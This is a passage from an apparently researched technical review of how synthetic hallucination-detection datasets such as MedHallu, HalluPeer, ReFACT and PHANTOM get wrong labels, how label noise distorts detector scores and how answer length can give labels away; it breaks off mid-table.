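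The correctness check matters most for the hard group, the altered answers that every judge accepts, because answers that are still correct after editing tend to end up there. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 altered answers are still correct, and that the judges unanimously accept 45 of these and 190 of the 950 wrong answers. The hard group then has 235 answers, and 45 of them (19%) have a false label, compared with 5% of all altered answers. If better judges unanimously accept the same 45 correct answers but only 48 of the wrong ones, the hard group shrinks to 93 answers and almost half its labels are false. In general, the better the judges are at rejecting wrong answers, the larger the share of the hard group that is actually correct.

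In *Teaching with Lies*, Pandit, Vinod and colleagues (2025) used altered answers from MedHallu and HaluEval to train the HaluCheck detectors. They presented the answers in order of difficulty (curriculum learning). They measured difficulty with MiniCheck, a fact-checking model that estimates the probability that a source supports a claim.

The paper describes ranking altered answers by how far MiniCheck's score falls, presumably from the correct answer to the altered one, with the largest falls counted as easiest. Its printed algorithm uses only the altered answer's score. The two rankings can disagree. For example, if one edit lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.50 and another lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40, the first counts as easier under the description because its fall is larger, but the second counts as easier under the algorithm because its final score is lower.

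Pandit and colleagues give the example of a question about whether induction chemotherapy, given before the main treatment, has a role in treating nasopharyngeal carcinoma, a cancer of the upper throat. The correct answer begins with the caveat that the evidence isn't conclusive. The altered answer is that the treatment plays a critical role in reducing the risk of metastasis in early-stage patients, and it scores 43% on MiniCheck. A flat statement that chemotherapy has no role scores 24%. Pandit and colleagues discarded altered answers that scored below 25% as too poorly grounded in the source and trained on the rest in order from lowest score to highest.

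Both versions of the ranking assume that every altered answer is wrong, so they treat a high MiniCheck score as a sign of a well-disguised error. But the score may also be high because the source supports the answer. An answer that is still correct after the edit and scores 0.95 would count as one of the hardest examples, and the detector would learn to reject it. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that MiniCheck's mistakes may carry over into training.

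Their test of different cut-offs suggests that such cases were not the majority. The larger detector, with 3 billion parameters, had an average F1 of 0.756 when they kept answers scoring from 0.25 to 1.00, and 0.712 when they also removed those above 0.75. If most of the top-scoring answers had been failed edits, removing them should have raised F1. This evidence is limited, though, because the test answers came from the same two datasets. A detector that had learned to reject certain correct answers could be marked right for doing so wherever the test labels had the same fault.

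Compared with random selection, the curriculum raised the larger detector's F1 from 0.694 to 0.759 on MedHallu and from 0.631 to 0.753 on HaluEval. The smaller detector's F1 on MedHallu rose from 0.528 to 0.664, but this is weak evidence of better detection. Its precision of 0.511 and accuracy of 0.527 imply that it flagged about nine answers in ten, and flagging every answer would have given an F1 of about 0.67.

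MedHallu's difficulty levels also correspond only loosely to MiniCheck's scores, which averaged 0.303 for easy answers, 0.379 for medium ones and 0.391 for hard ones.

### Different from the original, but still true

The correctness check in *MedHallu* compares the altered answer with the true one. This is reasonable when a question has one right answer, because a different answer will usually be wrong. It is much less reliable for a sentence from a long review, because many different statements about the same paper could be correct.

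Lin and colleagues made two checks for HalluPeer, one on the original reviews and one on the edits. Neither involved the paper under review. In the first check, they kept a review only if the model was highly confident that the meta-review had adopted the review's core opinion.

In a later search of real reviews, the team found small misstatements of the kind this check can miss. One reviewer wrote that an image generator used the language model phi-3, when the model named in the paper was Phi-2. Another asked why the authors had set a threshold of 0.5, when the threshold in the paper was 0.2. A meta-reviewer could adopt either reviewer's opinion without repeating the mistake. Such errors seem to be rare, since two experts who compared 1,161 reviews with the papers found only 20. The check also favours reviews that influenced the final decision, which Lin and colleagues accept in exchange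 for more reliable starting material.

In the second check, a model compared the edited sentence with the original. The team discarded the edit if the model judged them equivalent and kept it otherwise. Under the prompt's strict standard, two sentences are equivalent only if each entails the other and they match in emphasis, scope and certainty. In doubtful cases, the model must answer that they differ.

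Lin and colleagues took these criteria from research on rewording prompts without changing their meaning, where a strict standard keeps out bad rewordings. In HalluPeer, a strict standard lets in bad edits, because every edit that fails the equivalence test goes into the dataset. Changing "somewhat unclear" to "unclear" would be enough to fail the test, even though HalluPeer's definition of hallucination excludes tone and subjective judgment.

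An edit can also change a fact and still be true. For example, a paper's method might beat an earlier one on two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If a reviewer mentions only the CIFAR-10 result and the synthesis model replaces "CIFAR-10" with "ImageNet", the edit passes the check and is labeled a "hallucination", even though the paper supports both versions of the sentence.

If the phi-3 review had been a seed review and the model had happened to replace phi-3 with Phi-2, the edit would have corrected the reviewer's mistake. The dataset would then have labeled the false sentence as correct and the true one as a hallucination.

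### Why not have a model check the source?

A model could instead compare the altered answer with the source. In *MedHal* (2025), a medical dataset separate from MedHallu, Llama-3.3-70B writes the statements and then judges whether each is factual given its context. A weakness of this approach is that a model that misreads the context while writing may misread it again while checking. HalluPeer has a similar weakness because Qwen3-32B both made and checked the edits. *MedHal* also reports that, in question-answering samples inspected by hand, the model tended to restate the task in its answer, which led to incorrect samples.

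A model used for verification approves only the errors it can detect. If it has the same information as a detector, it will discard many of the subtle errors that selection was supposed to find, and the remaining test will be too easy. The builder can avoid some of these losses by giving the verifier information that the detector won't have, such as the seed answer, the exact words that changed and the relevant source passage. Even a weak model should be able to identify the wrong figure when given "40%", "14%" and the right sentence from the source. This information helps less with unsupported additions, because the verifier must still search the whole source to check them.

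### Human verification in ReFACT

Wang and colleagues had people check every altered answer before it entered ReFACT. They started with the best-scoring answers to well-rated questions on r/AskScience, a strictly moderated science forum. They kept answers of 500 to 1,000 characters, which left 10,282 question-answer pairs. Gemma-2-27B, an open model from Google, then altered the answers by negating a sentence or replacing a technical term. In an answer about ageing, for example, "your DNA" became "your RNA" in a sentence about the very small chance of a cell copying DNA incorrectly.

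They also used automatic filters. A classifier removed replacements that were synonyms, much like HalluPeer's check on edits. They then prompted a model to select the most convincing paragraph that was "still factually incorrect", a condition missing from HaluEval's prompt. However, their prompt begins with the statement that all the paragraphs are incorrect, which gives the model little reason to check.

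The annotators saw the question, the original answer and the altered one. To pass, an altered answer had to be coherent and relevant, conflict with scientific consensus, and have the changed words marked precisely. In a batch of 400, 58% of the negations and 57% of the replacements passed. At that rate, annotators would have to read about 1,740 altered answers to get the 1,001 in the final dataset.

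About 42% of the replacements were rejected even though the classifier had already screened them for synonyms, so checking for changed meaning was clearly not enough to ensure a usable example. Wang and colleagues don't give separate figures for each reason for rejection. Some of the rejected replacements may have been incoherent or badly marked, rather than correct answers with false labels.

The human check has limits too. Wang and colleagues describe the annotation as expert but don't give the annotators' scientific backgrounds. On 100 answers that three annotators all judged, pairs of annotators agreed 72.56% of the time. If each annotator passed about 57% of the answers, two of them deciding at random at that rate would agree about 51% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators' agreement would then be about 0.44. Li and colleagues reported 0.81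 on a similar scale for their labellers, who judged ordinary ChatGPT responses and could use a search engine. Wang and colleagues also mention a three-way consensus rule, which should have removed some disputed cases, but they report agreement only for those 100 answers.

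## How often are the labels wrong, and what do wrong labels do?

A dataset builder who alters a seed answer can label the altered version "hallucination" and the seed answer "correct" without reading either. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, write that injected hallucinations offer "only the illusion of control on label quality". A model told to hallucinate may fail to do so, and an answer assumed to be correct may already contain a hallucination. People also sometimes disagree about the right label.

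### How a label goes wrong

In the library example, changing "40%" to "two fifths" leaves the answer correct, so the label "hallucination" is wrong. A bad seed answer causes the opposite error. For example, "loans of books rose by 40%" would be labeled "correct" although it overgeneralizes. The right label for the unsupported detail "mostly picture books" depends on the criterion.

Failed edits cause wrong labels only in the hallucination class, and bad seed answers cause them only in the correct class. A bad seed answer can also hide a failed edit. If the seed answer contains the false claim "loans of books rose by 40%" and the synthesis model only rewords it, the claim is still false, so the label "hallucination" is right by accident.

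Human checks have found very different failure rates, from about one in ten replacements in HADES to more than four in ten edits in ReFACT. The edits rejected in ReFACT may include some that were incoherent or badly marked.

### A hand check of 100 responses

To check both classes, Zhang and colleagues drew 100 chatbot responses at random and judged by hand whether each response and its two GPT-4 rewrites were faithful.

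| Text | Faithful | Label in the training data | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot's original response | 41% | None | – |
| Rewrite meant to be faithful | 51% | Correct | 49% |
| Rewrite meant to hallucinate | 5% | Hallucination | 5% |

The faithful prompt repaired 11 of the 59 responses that contained a hallucination and introduced a hallucination into one of the 41 that didn't have one. This reduced the number of responses with hallucinations from 59 to 49, but those 49 were all labeled correct. Wrong labels were therefore almost ten times as common in the correct class as in the hallucination class, so the 27% average doesn't represent either class.

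The 5% figure probably overstates the hallucination prompt's reliability. Since 59 of the responses already contained a hallucination, GPT-4 could leave them unchanged and still produce a correctly labelled example. If all five faithful results came from the 41 faithful responses, the edit failed on 12% of the responses that needed it. The sample is also small, and five cases in 100 are compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 11%.

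GPT-4 had also played the chatbot, so in the faithful rewrites it was checking its own output. The standard may also have been strict. The knowledge supplied with OpenDialKG comes from a database of facts, and Zhang and colleagues asked the annotators of their test set whether that knowledge and the conversation fully supported the response. Many of the chatbot's hallucinations were attributes added to an entity, and some of those were presumably true, so a checker who accepted true additions would have found fewer than 49 wrong labels.

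### True, but not in the source

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, measured how much the choice of criterion matters. They studied questions with short reference answers, which researchers often use to test detectors. A model answers each question, and a program or an LLM judge labels the answer by comparing it with the reference. The model's answers are unaltered, but the labelling problem is the same.

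They define two criteria for an answer and its reference:

- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if the reference fails to support at least one of its claims.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts the reference, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false.

The criteria agree on most simple cases and part ways on true additions. The examples below are theirs, with the faithfulness column worked out from the definition:

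| Reference | Answer | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Lyon | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Paris | Paris, founded in 1887 | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| Paris | I am not sure | Correct | Correct |
| Blue | Blue, specifically a shade known as cerulean | Hallucination | Correct |

An answer counts as "correct" here if it contains no hallucination, even if it is unhelpful. For example, "I am not sure" would be a correct answer to a question about the capital of France.

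Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions from three datasets and had three small open models answer each one. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web if needed when the reference didn't settle a claim, and found hallucinations in 401 of them. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed with the first on 90.3% of them, a chance-corrected agreement of 0.81.

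Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination as any claim that the reference doesn't support or that it contradicts, and told the judge not to use outside knowledge. Another prompt asked for factual correctness and explained that a detail can be absent from the reference without contradicting it. These are the totals for three of the judges, added up over the three answering models:

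| Judge | Faithfulness prompt: correct answers flagged (of 499) | Faithfulness prompt: hallucinations missed (of 401) | Factual prompt: correct answers flagged | Factual prompt: hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 381 | 4 | 76 | 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 255 | 15 | 58 | 66 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84 | 43 | 54 | 58 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 76% of the factually correct answers and Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 17%. The lower rate doesn't make Claude the better judge of faithfulness, because GPT-5.4 may have followed the instruction more literally while Claude accepted true additions despite it. An older kind of labeller, a model trained to decide whether one text entails another, flagged 468 of the 499 answers (94%) when an answer passed only if the reference entailed all of it.

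The factual prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, so Valjakka and colleagues tested whether its structure explained the difference in results. They wrote a short factual prompt and a faithfulness prompt with a decision tree, then ran these and the two original prompts on GPT-5-mini. Adding the tree raised chance-corrected agreement with the human labels only from 0.71 to 0.74 for the factual prompts, and lowered it from 0.41 to 0.31 for the faithfulness prompts.

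In another experiment, they took 140 answers that both annotators had accepted and had a model delete everything except the core answer. When the question was which city the River Yarra flows through, for example, the model deleted the remark that Melbourne is the capital of Victoria. They discarded two faulty extractions, leaving 138 answers. With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5-mini flagged 73 of the full answers and 32 of the shortened ones. True additions therefore caused many of the false alarms, but something else must explain the remaining 32.

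The noise rate of a set of altered answers also depends on whether the dataset measures faithfulness or factuality. Suppose 300 of 1,000 altered answers contain an unsupported detail and no other error, and 100 of those details happen to be true. All 300 hallucination labels are right if the dataset measures faithfulness, but if it measures factuality, 100 of them are wrong, which is 10% of the 1,000 labels.

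Labels also become less certain as answers get longer. With the factual prompt, the three judges that agreed best with the main annotator gave a different label from the annotator's on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or parts of words) and on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. A longer answer contains more claims, and a single false one is enough to change the label.

### How good are human labels?

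Labels from paid annotators are sometimes wrong too. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, re-examined four datasets of texts labelled as consistent or inconsistent with a source. They had several language models label 160 examples from each dataset. When the models' combined label differed from the original, two of the researchers labelled the example again without seeing either label.

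| Dataset | Task | Wrong labels found |
|---|---|---|
| BEGIN | Dialogue | 21.2% |
| MNBM | News summaries | 16.9% |
| VitaminC | Fact-checking | 8.1% |
| PAWS | Paraphrases | 6.2% |

MNBM contains labels that Maynez and colleagues collected from trained annotators, and BEGIN is the second dataset on which Zhang and colleagues tested their detector. In one BEGIN example, the source calls Hillary Clinton the Democratic nominee for president in 2016, but the response "She is the nominee in 2016" was labeled "inconsistent". The true error rates may be higher than those in the table, because the researchers didn't check labels that the models agreed with.

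Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, separated wrong labels from ambiguous ones. They drew 1,749 examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks, after removing statements too vague to check. Four language models judged the examples, and other prompts screened the reasoning behind any verdict that differed from the label. People then read the remaining 344 examples and found 117 wrong labels (6.7% of the full set), 159 ambiguous examples (9.1%) and 68 where the model was wrong.

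Ambiguity often came from missing context. In one example, a reader had to know that "United" and the "Red Devils" are both Manchester United. In other cases, a word had two meanings, or it was unclear whether 1,000 is an acceptable rounding of 1,000.3. The two annotators assigned to each example initially agreed only 52.4% of the time, even though they were researchers on the project and spent about four minutes per example.

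Most of the corrections changed labels from unsupported to supported. The clean-up reduced the number of examples labelled as unsupported from 869 to 693 and raised the number labelled as supported from 872 to 897, even though it removed some supported examples as ambiguous. The original annotators seem to have missed support in the source more often than they missed errors. In the hand check by Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, most of the wrong labels were hallucinations marked as correct.

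Automatic labels aren't necessarily worse than these. *HIVE*, a detector for language models that generate text by refining a whole passage in steps, was trained on automatically labelled answers. *HIVE* (2026) reports that in an audit of 120 of these answers, 92.5% of the labels for correct or hallucinated matched the final human verdict, but only 78.3% of the labels for the type of hallucination did. Altered answers have an advantage in labelling the type if the builder chooses it in advance and the synthesis model follows the instruction.

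### Correcting a score for wrong labels

If the noise rate is known, it is sometimes possible to work out what a detector would have scored on clean labels. Suppose that each label is wrong with probability *n*, regardless of the answer and of the detector's verdict. A detector with true accuracy *a* matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy *m* is:

*m* = *a*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *a*)*n*

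Solving for the true accuracy gives:

*a* = (*m* − *n*) / (1 − 2*n*)

A detector that scores 85% on labels with 10% noise has a true accuracy of 0.75 / 0.80, or about 94%. A perfect detector would score only 90% on the same labels. The noise also shrinks a true difference of five percentage points between detectors to a measured difference of four.

The result is sensitive to *n*. A measured score of 85% corresponds to a true accuracy of 89% if the noise is 5% and 100% if it is 15%. An audit of 100 examples often can't distinguish those two noise rates.

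An experiment by Chen and colleagues provides a check on the formula. Their benchmark, TRIVIA+, contains 3,224 answers by language models to questions about a given source, labeled by human annotators. They flipped 15% of the test labels at random and scored their detectors again. According to the formula, the accuracy of one LLM judge should have dropped from 74.9% on the original human labels to 67.4%. It dropped to 66.4%. The accuracy of a few-shot judge, which also had a few worked examples in its prompt, should have dropped from 73.8% to 66.7%, and it dropped to 65.6%.

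The formula's prediction was further off for a detector that Chen and colleagues had fine-tuned (trained further on labelled examples). It predicts that accuracy drops from 72.7% to 65.9%, but the measured accuracy was 60.5%. They chose this detector's threshold to maximize F1 on the test labels, so the flipped labels probably changed the threshold as well as the scoring.

### When the two classes have different noise

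Altered answers rarely have the same noise in both classes. Let *e* be the share of altered answers that are still correct, and *s* the share of answers labelled "correct" that contain a hallucination. For a detector with true recall *r* and true false alarm rate *f*:

measured recall = (1 − *e*)*r* + *ef*

measured false alarm rate = (1 − *s*)*f* + *sr*

At the rates from the hand check, *e* = 5% and *s* = 49%, a good detector with a true recall of 90% and a true false alarm rate of 10% would have a measured recall of 86% and a measured false alarm rate of 49%. The recall is close to the truth, but the false alarm rate is much too high because the detector correctly flags most of the hallucinations labelled "correct". Anyone who trusted the labels would wrongly conclude that it flags about half of all correct answers.

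Using the average noise of 27% in the simple formula doesn't help. It turns the measured recall of 86% into 128%, which is impossible. With both noise rates known, the two equations above can be solved together. If *R* and *F* are the measured recall and false alarm rate:

*r* = [(1 − *s*)*R* − *eF*] / (1 − *e* − *s*)

*f* = [(1 − *e*)*F* − *sR*] / (1 − *e* − *s*)

These recover the true values of 90% and 10%. The builder therefore needs to audit each class separately, but most audits so far report only one overall rate.

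The simple formula can give a misleading figure for overall accuracy. In a set with equal numbers of each label, it averages the detector's accuracy on hallucinations and its accuracy on correct answers. But with the noise rates above, 72% of the answers really contain a hallucination. A cautious detector with a recall of 70% and a false alarm rate of 5% would classify 77% of the answers correctly, but the formula gives 82.5%.

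### When the detector makes the same mistakes

Both corrections assume that a detector is no more likely to misjudge a mislabelled answer than any other answer of the same class. Failed edits can easily break this assumption. An altered answer that is still correct may keep the synthesis model's wording, and a detector that has learned to recognize that wording will flag the answer as a hallucination. Because the label is also wrong, this error counts as a correct detection.

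A high score is therefore not evidence that the labels are correct. The fine-tuned detector of Chen and colleagues had an accuracy of 99.6% on HaluEval's question-answering data. If HaluEval's label errors were random, no detector could be expected to score higher than the share of correct labels, so at most about 0.4% of the labels could be wrong. But a detector that recognized altered answers by their wording could reach 99.6% even if many of the edits had failed.

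A more general formula needs no assumption about where the errors fall. Let *b* be the share of answers that the detector and the label both get wrong. Then:

*m* = *a* − *n* + 2*b*

For a measured accuracy of 85% and noise of 10%, this gives a true accuracy of 95% − 2*b*, which ranges from 95% if the detector repeats none of the label errors to 75% if it repeats them all. The earlier estimate of 94% is near the top of that range because it assumes the detector and the labels rarely err on the same answer.

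In TRIVIA+, Chen and colleagues tested how large the effect of wrong labels can be. They flipped labels at random, and they also replaced the human test labels with three other sets. The first set came from an LLM judge. For the second, called "dissenting worker" labels, they picked individual annotators and used their labels wherever these differed from the final ones. For the third, called "dissenting label" noise, they replaced randomly chosen final labels with labels from annotators who had disagreed.

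| Test labels | LLM judge, F1 / accuracy | Few-shot detector, F1 / accuracy | Fine-tuned detector, F1 / accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final human labels | 0.694 / 0.749 | 0.692 / 0.738 | 0.663 / 0.727 |
| LLM judge | – | 0.929 / 0.930 | 0.708 / 0.685 |
| Dissenting worker | 0.680 / 0.724 | 0.682 / 0.716 | 0.664 / 0.716 |
| Dissenting label | 0.651 / 0.707 | 0.636 / 0.684 | 0.612 / 0.665 |
| Random flips | 0.609 / 0.664 | 0.613 / 0.656 | 0.620 / 0.605 |

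The few-shot detector has an F1 of 0.929 against the judge's labels and 0.692 against the human ones. It uses the judge's prompt with three examples added, so it is hardly an independent check. The judge's labels were wrong on 25.1% of the answers, and by the formula, the detector and the judge were both wrong on about 22% of all the answers. The detector therefore repeated nearly nine in ten of the judge's mistakes, and these counted as correct when it was scored against the judge's labels.

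The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose while its accuracy fell. The judge flags about 47% of the answers as hallucinated, while the true share is near 35% according to the human labels. A higher base rate tends to raise F1 by itself.

Chen and colleagues state that every set of noisy labels had 15% noise, which conflicts with the judge's accuracy of 74.9%. The results also rule out 15% for the judge's test labels. If two sets of labels differ on 15% of the answers, replacing one with the other can't change a detector's accuracy by more than 15 percentage points, but the few-shot detector's accuracy changed by 19. The judge's labels were therefore noisier than the other three sets, so the rows of the table can't be compared directly.

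Labels from dissenting annotators did less damage than random flips. Chen and colleagues suggest that people and detectors struggle with the same difficult answers, whereas random flips also hit easy answers that a detector gets right. The detector's published score is then higher only because it shares more of the annotators' mistakes, which doesn't help users. The final human labels probably contain such mistakes too. After training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Majority votes should have removed many of the errors, but not those that most annotators made.

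The same thing can happen with labels produced by a simple rule. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compares labels based on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, with labels from an LLM judge. On one set of questions answered by a Llama model, a detector that used only the length of the answer scored 0.761 on the ROUGE labels and 0.686 on the judge's. A long answer tends to have low overlap with a short reference even if it is correct, so a detector that rates long answers as more likely to be wrong will often make the same errors as ROUGE. On two other sets, however, the length detector's score changed by no more than 0.02.

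Shared errors can also change which detector looks best. Nahum and colleagues fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on examples from the four datasets with their original labels. It ranked second of nine models on the original test labels, with an AUROC of 0.84, but eighth on the corrected labels, with 0.80. GPT-4 rose from third (0.81) to first (0.93). DeBERTa had probably learned some of the annotators' mistakes. But the comparison favours GPT-4, which was one of the models used to find the errors. The researchers changed a label only when the models' combined verdict differed from it, so every correction moved the labels closer to that verdict.

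Seo and colleagues avoided this by not ranking the four models that had helped find the errors. MiniCheck, the fact-checking model that Pandit and colleagues used to measure difficulty, still fell from second to fifth of nine once the wrong labels were corrected and the ambiguous examples removed. Its F1, averaged over the two classes, rose from 73.4 to 81.2, but the larger models improved more. The reasoning model o1, for example, rose from 72.7 to 85.4.

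### What wrong labels do in training

A detector can learn the right rule even when many labels are wrong, because it can learn the more common label for each kind of text. Zhang and colleagues checked 200 rewrites by hand. Of the 144 that contained a hallucination, 95 had the right label and 49 were labeled "correct". Of the 56 faithful rewrites, 51 had the right label. Almost half of the "correct" labels were therefore wrong, but most hallucinations and most faithful rewrites still had the right label.

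This works only if the wrong labels are spread evenly across the kinds of error, which they probably aren't. The 48 faulty responses that GPT-4 failed to repair contained mistakes from the chatbot's ordinary answers, while the correctly labelled hallucinations included errors that GPT-4 had inserted on request. If the two kinds differ, the detector learns to flag inserted errors and to accept some of the natural ones it is meant to catch.

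Cleaner labels went with better results for the detector of Zhang and colleagues. When the chatbot's original responses replaced rewritten ones as the correct class, the detector did worse, and the share of wrong labels in that class rose from 49% to 59%, judging by the hand check. The labels may not be the whole reason, because the change also left only one of the two classes rewritten.

On TRIVIA+, training on noisy labels did less harm. The fine-tuned detector's F1 on the human test labels fell from 0.663 after training on clean labels to 0.643 with labels from the LLM judge, 0.638 with dissenting workers, 0.632 with dissenting labels and 0.631 with random flips. Its accuracy also fell with the first three kinds of noisy labels, but rose slightly with random flips, from 0.727 to 0.732. The few-shot detector sees only three labelled examples, and its scores hardly changed.

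Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that noise hinders detection significantly when it depends on the answer, as opposed to being random. Their training results don't support this contrast, and they acknowledge finding no significant difference between the two kinds. Random flips gave the lowest F1 of the four, and the judge's labels, which appear to have been the noisiest, gave the highest. The differences are also small for a test set of 645 answers, where each accuracy has a sampling error of about 3.5 percentage points either way.

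Some wrong labels may be fixable before training. Nahum and colleagues used their group of language models to find training examples whose labels contradicted the group's confident predictions, then either removed those examples or reversed their labels. This raised the AUROC of the fine-tuned models by up to 4%, while doing the same to randomly chosen examples gave no such gain. When the models were very confident, reversing the labels worked better than removing the examples, probably because it kept the training set larger.

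The method is riskier for altered answers. When the models confidently disagree with a label, the edit may have failed to introduce an error, or the error may be too subtle for the models to detect. Reversing the label in the second case would train the detector to accept the errors that are hardest to find.

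## Can altered answers be recognised without checking the facts?

An altered answer can have the right label and still be a poor test of a detector, because its length or wording may reveal the label. Two altered answers from HaluBench, a benchmark of questions about given sources, show the difference. *Lynx* (Ravi, Mielczarek and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark together with a detector.

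One question asks which team kicked the longest field goal in an American football game. According to the match report, the Chiefs kicked one of 42 yards and the Rams one of 41. The altered answer is "Rams", which nobody could recognise as wrong without reading the report. The other question asks for PepsiCo's fixed asset turnover ratio, rounded to two decimal places, and the altered answer is "3.7%". The ratio isn't normally written as a percentage, and 3.7 has only one decimal place, so a reader can doubt the answer without opening PepsiCo's accounts.

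### Withholding the evidence

Researchers check a dataset for such giveaways by training a classifier on only part of the input and seeing whether it still predicts the label. The idea comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text (the premise) supports, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues and, separately, Poliak and colleagues trained classifiers that saw only the hypothesis. Because the label describes how the two texts relate, such a classifier should do no better than guessing if the dataset has no giveaways. On SNLI, a large dataset with three classes, the simple classifier used by Gururangan and colleagues was right about 67% of the time.

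The cause was how people had made the dataset. Crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. For the false ones, they often used negative words such as "nobody", and the classifier learned to associate these words with contradiction. A synthesis model also writes false text on request, so its text may contain similar patterns.

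For altered answers, the test has several versions:

| Input to the classifier | What it can use |
|---|---|
| Length of the answer | Number of words |
| Answer | Also wording, style and general knowledge |
| Question and answer | Also whether the answer fits the question |
| Source, question and answer | Also the evidence |

A classifier that is given only the answer can score highly even when there is no artefact. A large language model's training data may include the fact that Chris Brown sings "Yeah 3x", in which case the model can reject an altered answer that names LeBron James. A classifier that uses only the answer's length can't check facts this way, so its score is the easiest to interpret. A low score doesn't rule out an artefact either, because a stronger classifier might detect a cue that a weaker one missed.

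If the classifier sees the question, both answers to it must go into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise "U.S. Highway 60" might be in the training set, labelled as correct, and "U.S. Highway 70" in the test set. A classifier that had memorised the question with its correct answer could then label the second answer as altered just because it is different.

### Five more words

HaluEval allows an altered answer to be about five words longer than the right answer, which can make it several times as long when the right answer is short. ChatGPT also seems to have sometimes exceeded this limit. Ravi and colleagues reprint a HaluEval question about which city 750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are in. "New York City" would be enough, but the altered answer is ten words longer: "750 7th Avenue and 101 Park Avenue are located in Albany, New York." A classifier that flagged every full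 sentence would catch this error without checking where either building is.

This example shows how a length cue gets into the data, but not how strong the cue is across 10,000 questions. *The Illusion of Progress* plots the lengths of HaluEval's answers and reports that the hallucinated ones tend to be longer. It doesn't give the accuracy or AUROC of a length-only classifier on HaluEval, although it does for three other datasets.

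### Long errors in financial answers

*Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, November 2026) gives enough detail to estimate how well a word count could identify hallucinated answers. It examines 15,443 pairs of answers from PHANTOM, a benchmark of questions about company filings with the US financial regulator. Each pair has one faithful and one hallucinated answer to the same question.

| Answers | Mean length | Shortest | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
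|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 76.5 words | 28 | 55 | 67 | 88 |
| Faithful | 35.0 words | 1 | 2 | 25 | 55 |

A detector that looked only at length and flagged every answer of at least 28 words would catch every hallucination, because none is shorter. At least half of the faithful answers have 25 words or fewer, so it would correctly leave those unflagged. Its accuracy on this balanced set would therefore be at least 75%.

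The same figures limit the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer is longer than a randomly chosen faithful one. The shorter half of the faithful answers are all shorter than any hallucinated answer, which contributes 0.50. The next quarter have 25 to 55 words, and about three quarters of the hallucinated answers are at least as long as any of these, which adds 0.19. The AUROC is therefore at least about 0.69. It would be 0.94 if the hallucinated answer were longer in every comparison that the quartiles leave open.

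According to Chen, Zhu and Wang, one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote both the faithful and the hallucinated answers in PHANTOM from excerpts of about 500 tokens, and human experts validated a subset. The difference in length probably comes from what the model was asked to do, since it can't come from a difference between human and machine writers. Many of the faithful answers look like brief extracts from the filing, while every hallucinated answer has at least 28 words.

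The builders then placed each excerpt inside longer stretches of filing text, from 2,000 to 30,000 tokens. The 15,443 pairs cover all these versions, so many of the answers are presumably repeats. The sample is therefore weaker evidence than its size suggests, but only a very unusual selection of repeats could produce the whole difference.

Checking whether an answer contained a digit barely helped, since 71.1% of the hallucinated answers did and so did 66.9% of the faithful ones. The amount of text copied from the source was more informative. Chen, Zhu and Wang measured the share of an answer's three-word sequences that also appeared in the source, and the median was 0.338 for hallucinated answers and 0.545 for faithful ones. The middle half of the hallucinated answers scored between 0.241 and 0.453, while the faithful ones were spread from very little overlap to near-verbatim quotation.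 A detector could therefore learn to flag moderate overlap and pass both extremes, which has little to do with whether an answer is true. However, this measure also depends on length, because at least a quarter of the faithful answers have only one or two words and so contain no three-word sequence.

### Natural errors are longer too

A detector that uses length isn't necessarily exploiting a flaw in the dataset, because length can also help identify errors that weren't introduced deliberately. *The Illusion of Progress* tested this on ordinary answers from two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which an LLM judge labelled. Across three sets of questions and two ways of prompting, answer length alone gave an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.73.

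Length was competitive with some detectors designed for the purpose. When Mistral had a few example answers in its prompt, length averaged 0.693 over the three sets, compared with 0.635 for perplexity, which measures how improbable the words of an answer are according to the model. Semantic entropy, which measures how much the model's answers differ in meaning when it answers several times, scored 0.732.

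The study suggests, but doesn't test, two reasons for the pattern. A model may elaborate to keep a false answer coherent, and an early mistake may lead to more mistakes.

Refusals are another possible cause, because the study counts them as hallucinations, and a refusal such as "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than a short answer such as "Paris". Llama, with example answers in its prompt, refused 692 of the 3,610 questions in one set, and these refusals made up about 27% of the answers counted as wrong. But refusals can't be the whole explanation, because the highest AUROC, 0.729, came from Mistral on trivia questions, where its 11 refusals made up only about 1% of the wrong answers.

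Length is therefore a real but modest sign of error in some natural data, so removing it completely from a synthetic dataset would make the dataset less realistic in that respect. It becomes a problem when it is a much stronger cue in the synthetic data than in natural data, or when it points the other way. A detector trained on such data gives length too much weight and will flag thorough answers that are correct. The best way to check for this is to compare length-only scores for altered answers and natural errors on the same task. PHANTOM's range of 0.69 to 0.94 overlaps with the natural range of 0.62 to 0.73, but the two are not directly comparable because the first comes from financial filings and the second from general-knowledge questions.

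### Matching by length

A builder who wants to rule out length can select answers so that both classes have the same distribution of lengths. The method is to sort the answers into bins by word count and keep equal numbers of faithful and altered answers from each bin. Here is an invented example:

| Words | Faithful answers | Altered answers | Kept from each class |
|---|---|---|---|
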